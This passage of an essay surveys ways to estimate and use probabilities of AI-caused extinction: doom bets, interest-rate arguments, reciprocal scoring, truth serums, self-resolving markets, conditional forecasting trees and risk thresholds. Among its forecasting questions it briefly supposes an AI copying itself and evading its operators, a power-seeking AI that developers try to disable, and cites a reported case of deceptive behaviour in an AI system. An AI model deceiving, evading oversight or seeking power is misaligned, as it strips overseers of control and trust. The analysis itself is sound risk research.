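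If money earns 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. With a probability *q* of doom, the bet breaks even when the expected repayment equals that amount:

(1 − *q*) × $200 = $129, so *q* ≈ 35%

On this calculation, Yudkowsky's side is attractive to someone who puts the risk above 35%, and Caplan's to someone who puts it below. If there is also a 10% chance that Yudkowsky won't pay if the world survives, the break-even point falls to 28%.

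The calculation assumes that both men are choosing between spending $100 now and having money in 2030. If Caplan would have saved the $100 anyway, extinction would make his savings as worthless as the bet. He then only has to compare the payoffs if he survives, which are $200 from the bet and $129 from saving at 2%, so the bet is better whatever the risk. Caplan recognised this, calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the bank would be the better choice even if he were almost certain of doom. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan.

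We also cannot infer from the bet that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35%. He explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and he hoped to exploit Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet on the same terms, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 against $500. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a much larger one. The other bettor, who estimated the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024. This is equivalent to borrowing at about 20% a year above inflation, and the break-even risk is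 about 46%. But someone who believes that campaigning could prevent a catastrophe might accept these terms even if they thought the risk was much lower, because the money would be far more useful now than later.

### Earlier events and later judges

Traders can also bet on events that might precede a catastrophe and that would leave people alive to collect. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. For AI, the event might be a confirmed case of a system copying itself and evading its operators. The price of such a contract supplies one of the three numbers in

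P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

The conditional-tree experts put the chance of a warning incident at 54%, and the chance of extinction at 23.4% if it happens and 10.5% if it doesn't, which implies an overall extinction risk of about 17%. If a reliable market priced the incident at 20%, their overall estimate should fall to about 13%. Someone whose two conditional probabilities were a tenth as high would get 1.3% from the same price. A market could provide a probability for the incident, but people would still have to judge what the incident implies about extinction, which is where they differ most.

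Another approach is to have survivors judge the risk in hindsight. The creator of one Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, promises to poll experts in 2100, including any superintelligences, on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. In September 2025 the price was 38%, apparently with only 17 traders. Self-resolving markets pay according to other people's forecasts, so they don't have to wait for the event.

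That price would understate the risk even if all traders and future experts were perfectly rational, because the poll takes place only if humanity survives. Suppose the correct probability was equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so that the overall risk was 50%. Humanity would survive to hold the poll in 90% of the lower-risk cases and 10% of the higher-risk ones, so 90% of polls would give an answer of 10% and the rest would give 90%. The average answer would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, so traders should set the price at 18%.

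### Interest rates and the end of the world

A survival contract always costs the same as a bond, but the risk of extinction could make both cheaper compared with money today. People who doubt that they will be alive in ten years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause extinction. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to make everyone rich, because people who will soon have plenty also have little reason to save. In the simplest model,

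*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so it would raise the rate to 4%. Growth of 30% a year without any risk would raise it to 31%.

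There is some evidence that people respond to the risk of death in this way. Chow and colleagues' original online essay cites a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these studies concern individual deaths, and nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction.

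Chow and colleagues used Cotra's 2022 timeline for transformative AI and assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone. Their model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrives. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years or bonds were badly overpriced.

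This argument concerns when transformative AI will arrive, and is almost useless for estimating whether that AI will be fatal. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed chance that it kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Smaller risks would be impossible to detect. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI would add 0.04 percentage points to the rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add 0.005. By comparison, the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

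Investors who think the market is wrong may also be unable to profit from correcting it. Someone who shorts bonds to bet on higher rates benefits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the profits. Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden AI takeover could prevent this. They reply that a pessimist can instead borrow cheaply and spend the money now, which doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. But this requires a lender willing to wait decades, and most people can't borrow enough to affect the price of government bonds.

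Other objections concern the direction of the effect. People who fear a disaster they might survive may save more, which lowers rates, so global catastrophe and extinction could have opposite effects. Growth doesn't always raise rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods that people badly want, extra money could stay valuable however rich they become. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this case but note that extinction risk would still raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If the gains from AI go mostly to owners of risky assets, households that buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and save more.

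### What interest rates have done

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years would produce a rise of that size, but the timing counts against AI as the cause. In data to the end of 2025, four such estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

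Andrews and Farboodi found a similar pattern around 30 releases by four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, each release would have lowered the yearly probability that investors assigned to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. If those effects were permanent, the 30 releases would have lowered it by nearly three percentage points in total. It is hard to believe that investors thought such outcomes that likely to begin with, or that faster AI progress made them seem less likely.

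Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Fed governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, while Fed chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates. Given this disagreement, a fall in yields could mean that investors are less afraid of extinction, expect AI to make bondholders poorer, or trust the government more to repay its debts.

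## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked

A prediction market can't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, and nobody can calculate a Brier score without an outcome. Some researchers have tried scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead. Others look for events in the next few years that should change the long-range estimate.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best guess at their median is also your best guess at the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that are long-range or about what a policy would achieve.

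In one example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A careless guess is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three forecasters choose the same one of these numbers, they all win and nobody gains by switching. Careful work becomes the only stable strategy if the prize is worth the effort, everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. That last belief is hard to sustain for AI risk, because the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration worked for weeks and their estimates were still far apart.

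The method fails completely when both teams make the same error. Suppose the same reading list leads both teams to a median estimate of 5% when the best available evidence supports 0.5%. Because the medians match, everyone wins the full prize. A forecaster who notices the mistake but expects the other team to miss it still does best by answering 5%.

Karger and colleagues think that a large team with a good record is unlikely to miss information that the other team has found. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But the person who finds it also has to convince teammates, since one member out of 50 barely changes the median forecast. The chances are also not independent if everyone searches in the same places.

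In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions that would resolve within four weeks. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284, who forecast ten quantities, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, where lower is better.

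| Group | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for the central forecasts and slightly worse for the full range. This is good evidence that it can motivate people to try. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel with a proven record, on questions where current data were a good guide, whereas no panel has a proven record on human extinction.

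In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. Their answers converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards forecasters for agreeing.

The Forecasting Research Institute used similar bonuses in the XPT, partly to find out whether skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050 should help answer this. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that the benefits may extend only one to five years ahead, though they think even that could save many lives.

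### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from giving an unusual opinion, even a sincere one. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to remove that penalty. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. The chosen answer earns

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a positive score. Respondents also earn a separate payment for predicting the shares accurately.

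Suppose a survey asks a large number of AI researchers whether the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is at least 10%. They all initially believe that the share who privately think "yes" is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. A researcher who thinks "yes" treats their own opinion as evidence that others share it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the share is 60% rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so this researcher predicts that 50% will answer "yes". By the same reasoning, a researcher who thinks "no" predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

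| True share of "yes" | Average prediction for "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The researcher who thinks "yes" gives the first row a 75% chance and so expects to score 0.11 by answering honestly and −0.19 by lying. The one who thinks "no" gives the first row a one-in-three chance and expects 0.05 by answering honestly and −0.28 by lying.

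Honesty is the best strategy here because the respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, adjust those beliefs in the same way based on their own opinion, and expect everyone else to be honest. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. It could therefore discourage joke answers and encourage researchers to admit opinions they find embarrassing.

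An honest answer can still be wrong. If 60% of researchers think "yes" because they all trusted the same flawed paper, "yes" still scores 0.34, the same as if the danger were real. The method can sometimes expose a common mistake, but only if some people know better. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, which exposes the mistake.

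### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses a late participant's forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market has some chance of closing. The organiser then pays all but a few of them according to the final forecast, *q*. Someone who reported *p* gets

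score = *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected score is highest when *p* equals the value the forecaster expects *q* to have on average. For example, a forecaster who puts a risk at 20% might think the last participant will learn one more fact, which has a 25% chance of raising the estimate to 50% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, so the forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting their honest estimate. A forecaster who expected the extra evidence to raise the estimate on average should already have raised their own.

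This reasoning assumes that the last participant knows everything you know, reports honestly and interprets evidence as you do. People who disagree about AI risk often interpret evidence differently. If the last participant is equally likely to be a typical sceptic (0.12%) or a typical concerned member (20%) of the adversarial collaboration, everyone does best by reporting about 10%, whatever they believe. And if everyone in the market shares a false belief, the last participant will probably share it too.

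*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on such schemes, arguing that an ordinary market settled at its own final price is a bubble, since the contract is worth only what traders expect others to pay. It also discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of results on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. Its success is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real results to determine their winnings. Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism is better than a bubble because a later forecaster may know more, but that advantage depends on the assumptions above.

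### When LEAP reported shares as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted its expert panel, LEAP, to forecast whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, but no single measurement could settle that. It therefore asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each description as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these predicted vote shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress, which is an easy mistake to make when opinions stand in for outcomes.

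A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Two LEAP experts could likewise both answer 23% but hold different beliefs. One might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will nevertheless call it rapid. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will.

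To get a probability from a predicted average share, we would need two more numbers:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't

The survey did not collect estimates of those two shares, and the chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% depends on them. It is 19% if the shares are 80% and 10%, and 7.5% if they are 60% and 20%.

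In November 2025, after readers objected, the institute corrected the wording. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers accurately, but the answers still aren't probabilities of the scenarios, so anyone who wants to combine LEAP's separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress has to get those probabilities elsewhere.

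### Building conditional trees

Forecasters can avoid opinion polls by predicting nearer events that people will be able to check. The conditional trees mentioned earlier do this for human extinction from AI by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

In interviews of about an hour each, 21 experts and three superforecasters first estimated the probability of extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, following a path of increasingly strong warnings. The result is a tree in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen".

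The research team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria. For example, one interviewee worried that AI might deny many people control over an important part of their lives. In the resulting question, any of five measurable restrictions would count, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election.

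The interviewees were not a representative sample. The team found the experts through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. To decide which questions were most useful, the team surveyed two groups with opposite views. Eight sceptical superforecasters, whose average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Five people familiar with the concerned experts' views also ranked the questions. The team then chose 11 of its own questions and two from Metaculus for a longer survey, which the superforecasters answered in full. Eleven concerned experts, whose average estimate was 17%, answered three or six questions each. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two more of the team's questions and eight more from forecasting sites.

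### Measuring how informative a question is

A question is informative if its answer would change a person's estimate a lot and that answer has a reasonable chance of occurring. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change from an old estimate *q* to a new estimate *p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing it by the person's initial uncertainty, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), gives a score from 0% to 100%. A score of 100% would mean the answer settles whether extinction will happen.

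One superforecaster's answers about the restrictions on voting, money, movement and so on show how this works. The forecaster put extinction at 0.1% and gave the restrictions a 0.5% chance by 2030. If they happened, the estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. By Bayes' rule,

P(restrictions | extinction) = 10% × 0.5% ÷ 0.1% = 50%

The forecaster was therefore assuming that half of all futures in which AI causes extinction by 2100 would include these restrictions by 2030. By the same calculation, 0.45% of futures without extinction would include them. The restrictions are about 111 times as likely in futures with extinction, so seeing them by 2030 would raise the odds of extinction from 1:999 to about 1:9, a probability of 10%. If 2030 passes without them, the probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The question's score for this person is 25%, which is very high.

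Participants often gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance can't consistently give the restrictions a 5% chance and extinction a 10% chance if the restrictions happen, because those last two answers alone imply at least a 0.5% chance of extinction. The researchers checked for such contradictions and asked participants to revise their answers.

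As with Bayesian networks, observing one of these events is different from causing it. The shutdown of a dangerous AI system is evidence that the risk from AI is higher, but preventing the shutdown would increase that risk further.

### Which questions scored best

The table gives average scores for the most informative questions in either group.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
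| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response barely reduces the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI restricts many people's money, votes, movement, internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think a pathogen that threatens extinction is feasible and could be cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
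| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence in a test (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

As in the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics looked mostly for concrete harm, while the concerned group looked mostly for news about alignment. Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters rated questions from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions from forecasting sites. This is encouraging, though the sites don't choose questions for how informative they are.

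The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, and one person's answers could decide the order. The superforecaster with the 25% score accounts for most of the 3.6% average on the restrictions question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute survey two months earlier, the same person's answers had given that question a score of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, scores from the two surveys had a correlation of only 0.03. Deep learning revenue came second among these questions in the longer survey, although every superforecaster had given it zero in the earlier one.

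The experts' 23.4% and 10.5% chances of extinction, with and without a power-seeking incident, also need care because the researchers calculated them and no expert gave either figure. Each expert had answered different questions, so the researchers multiplied the group's 17% average by the average proportional change.

More disappointingly, the experts expected to learn little by 2030. Their average score was 0.6% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for the later ones, so the answer to a typical 2030 question would remove less than 1% of their uncertainty.

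Several events together could have a much larger effect. The superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of outcomes on four questions, about the restrictions, the pathogen, the million deaths and the power-seeking system. Their estimate of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Their average starting estimate had by then risen to 0.94%, mainly because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs.

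### Whether any have resolved

Most of the questions in the table can't resolve negatively until 2030 or later, but several could resolve positively at any time. The power-seeking question, for example, would resolve positively if a system that cost at least $5 million carried out a cyberattack on its own and its developers then tried to disable it.

One question from the longer survey, whether an AI system will behave deceptively by 2030, seems to have resolved "yes" already. A leading company's public report of deceptive behaviour in its own state-of-the-art system is enough for a "yes", and OpenAI published such a report about GPT-5 in August 2025. On average, the superforecasters had expected a "yes" to multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 3.2, and the experts had expected it to multiply theirs by 1.1.

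That report doesn't seem like a good reason for anyone to become three times as worried. The interviewee who inspired the question had imagined a deployed system doing something bad that investigators found was not a mistake, which would be much more alarming than deception recorded in a company's evaluation. The restrictions question has a similar weakness, since a government could meet its conditions by using AI to block lawful websites for a tenth of its people while keeping full control of the AI.

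McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as they predicted. Someone who predicted moving from 0.1% to 10% and did so would be consistent, but the 10% would still be a judgment that nobody could check.

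## Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Governments may have to act on such judgments long before any outcome could confirm them. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which rejects reference classes for AI catastrophe, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on these probabilities to justify policies that restrict people's freedom. They do not object to forecasting existential risk as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

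### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. The first is an inductive argument, which uses the frequency of similar past events. It fails for existential risk from AI because there is no good reference class. The second is a deductive argument, which works out the probability from a reliable model. Physicists can do this for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

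That leaves subjective probability, where the forecaster asks people to trust a judgment without a full explanation. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models would burden everyone who benefits from them, and it would owe those people reasons they could examine, which an expert's 3% estimate does not provide. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if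 the risk were negligible.

AI as Normal Technology republished the essay in autumn 2026. Its new introduction, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, calls the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. Narayanan also advises LEAP, so he does not object to expert forecasting in general.

### Testing the premises

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can derive the whole probability from past frequencies or from theory. Their argument against track records is weaker. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then under a logarithmic score it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better, and under the Brier score about a trillion. They conclude that nobody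 could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

Testing whether forecasters overestimate small probabilities takes so many questions mainly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. An organiser could reduce the number by asking only about such events. Suppose a forecaster answers 1% to 500 independent questions about events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were correct, the probability of that would be only 0.7%. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to reveal the overestimate. Detecting a forecaster who says 0.01% when the truth is one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions, though, and we still wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting rare events carries over to AI.

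They also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are drawn to AI safety and to forecasting. That seems plausible. Their argument about the logarithmic score is weaker. Because this score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% when the event happens, they expect uncertain forecasters to answer near the top of their range. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best answer under this score is the mean, 0.505%. That is far above 0.01%, but it isn't an overestimate, because it is also the fair betting price.

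The political premise is the strongest, but it can't settle the matter alone, because doing nothing also needs a justification. If a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, then on costs and benefits alone, rejecting it makes sense only if that chance is below 0.2%, whether or not anybody has stated a number. Readers commenting at AI as Normal Technology made the general point that any choice of priorities reflects a view about what is likely. One of them also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself an unverified judgment about existential risk.

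This reply is effective against the argument for ignoring the risk. It is less effective against the argument about legitimacy, since a government might lack the right to impose a rule it correctly expects to be beneficial. But governments restrict people under uncertainty all the time, and if they had to wait for reasons that no reasonable person could reject, they could do very little about any unprecedented danger.

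A reader raised a different objection, asking what the probabilities assume about prevention. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low probability of impact. That low probability would not be a reason to leave the asteroid alone. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% without regulation and 1% with it, and a forecaster thinks regulation is 90% likely. The forecaster will correctly report 1.4%. A government that finds 1.4% tolerable and drops its plans to regulate will face a risk of 5%. Policymakers need both conditional figures, and most published estimates provide neither.

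### Three purposes

How accurate a probability has to be depends on what people want it for. Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes.

Prediction is the most demanding use of these probabilities, because comparing a policy's expected costs and benefits, or pricing insurance, requires an estimate close to the truth.

A policymaker deciding which of two catastrophes deserves more attention may need to know only which is more probable. People can agree on priorities even when their estimates differ widely. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters differed eightfold on the probability of extinction from AI, but both gave AI the largest share of extra money. Saeri and colleagues likewise use their panel's figures to rank 24 risks, and warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. However, a ranking of risks does not show which measures should come first, because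 the largest risk may be the hardest to reduce.

Coordination often requires the least accuracy. Negotiators who all accept that a risk is at least 0.1% might agree to pay for research without deciding whether it is 0.38% or 3%. Sometimes they need no number. The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority contained no probability, and leaders of rival companies signed it. A number can even make agreement harder. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower.

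Rowe and Beard add that a wide range can be informative. They cite an estimate that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to the risk, although policymakers may conclude that so little is known that they can ignore it. If the two ends were equally likely to be right, the mean would be about 3.5% a year. However, this argument works only if there is evidence for the upper end. A range that is wide only because nothing is known, such as 0% to 80% for an alien landing, shouldn't worry a government.

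### What an eightfold difference changes

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of human extinction by 1% of its value, so that a risk of 3% would become 2.97%. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × risk × 0.01

The table applies this to the XPT's two medians and to risks a thousand times smaller. The last column assumes governments would together pay up to $1 million for each expected life saved.

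| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Most the measure should cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 million | $2.4 trillion |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | $304 billion |
| 0.003% | 2,400 | $2.4 billion |
| 0.00038% | 304 | $304 million |

When a measure is judged on its own, the choice between the experts' estimate and the superforecasters' matters only if the measure costs between $304 billion and $2.4 trillion. A long halt to AI development might fall in that range. Either estimate would justify a $1 billion testing programme, and neither would justify a $5 trillion restriction. The choice could also matter when the money could be spent on something else. A health programme that would save a million lives for the same cost is better than the AI measure if the risk is 0.38%, but worse if it is 3%.

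A thousandfold error changes much more. The testing programme would still be worthwhile at 0.003% but not at 0.00038%, and a $100 billion measure would not be worthwhile at either. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can exclude risks so low. Yet a $100 million research programme is worthwhile in every row. Baum makes the general point in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that an action which reduces a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk.

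As with fault trees, an error in estimating the overall risk needn't change which of two equally costly measures is better. We also can't tell from the size of the risk whether a measure helps or harms. If restricting AI would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher estimate of the risk is a stronger reason not to restrict it. The 1% reduction in the table is an assumption, and for most real proposals the reduction would be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

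Counting future generations can make the probability almost irrelevant. If extinction would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives, the measure would save 380 million expected lives even in the bottom row, and nearly any cost would seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly objects that almost any cost becomes tolerable once extinction enters a calculation. The table shows that this isn't true if the calculation counts only people alive now. The comparison with Pascal's wager also doesn't fit people who put the risk at 10% or more, because their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

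In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up essay from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning for biological risks. They mention a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly ignored the report, so a better-founded estimate does not guarantee that they will act.

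### Tolerable risk

Some industries decide in advance how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

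If we spread the XPT medians evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, which falls in the British middle band. The experts' 3% gives about 1 in 2,600, which falls in the unacceptable band. The eightfold difference therefore matters by this standard. But the standard was set for the death of one person, and most people would want a much lower limit for an event that kills everyone.

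In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), AI researcher Stuart Russell proposes a limit on acceptable extinction risk. He reasons that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He calls today's AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which is consistent with a risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 5,000 times above his looser limit. The probabilities Thorstad assigns to Carlsmith's premises imply a risk of about 4 in a billion a year, which would meet the looser limit but not the stricter one.

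With a threshold this low, showing that AI is too dangerous takes far less precision than showing that it is safe enough. Either XPT group's estimate could be several thousand times too high and still exceed the threshold. To certify that AI is safe enough, a regulator would need evidence that the annual probability of catastrophe is below one in 100 million. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. An aircraft maker can't test a new model for the equivalent three billion flight-hours either, but its engineers can calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of parts.

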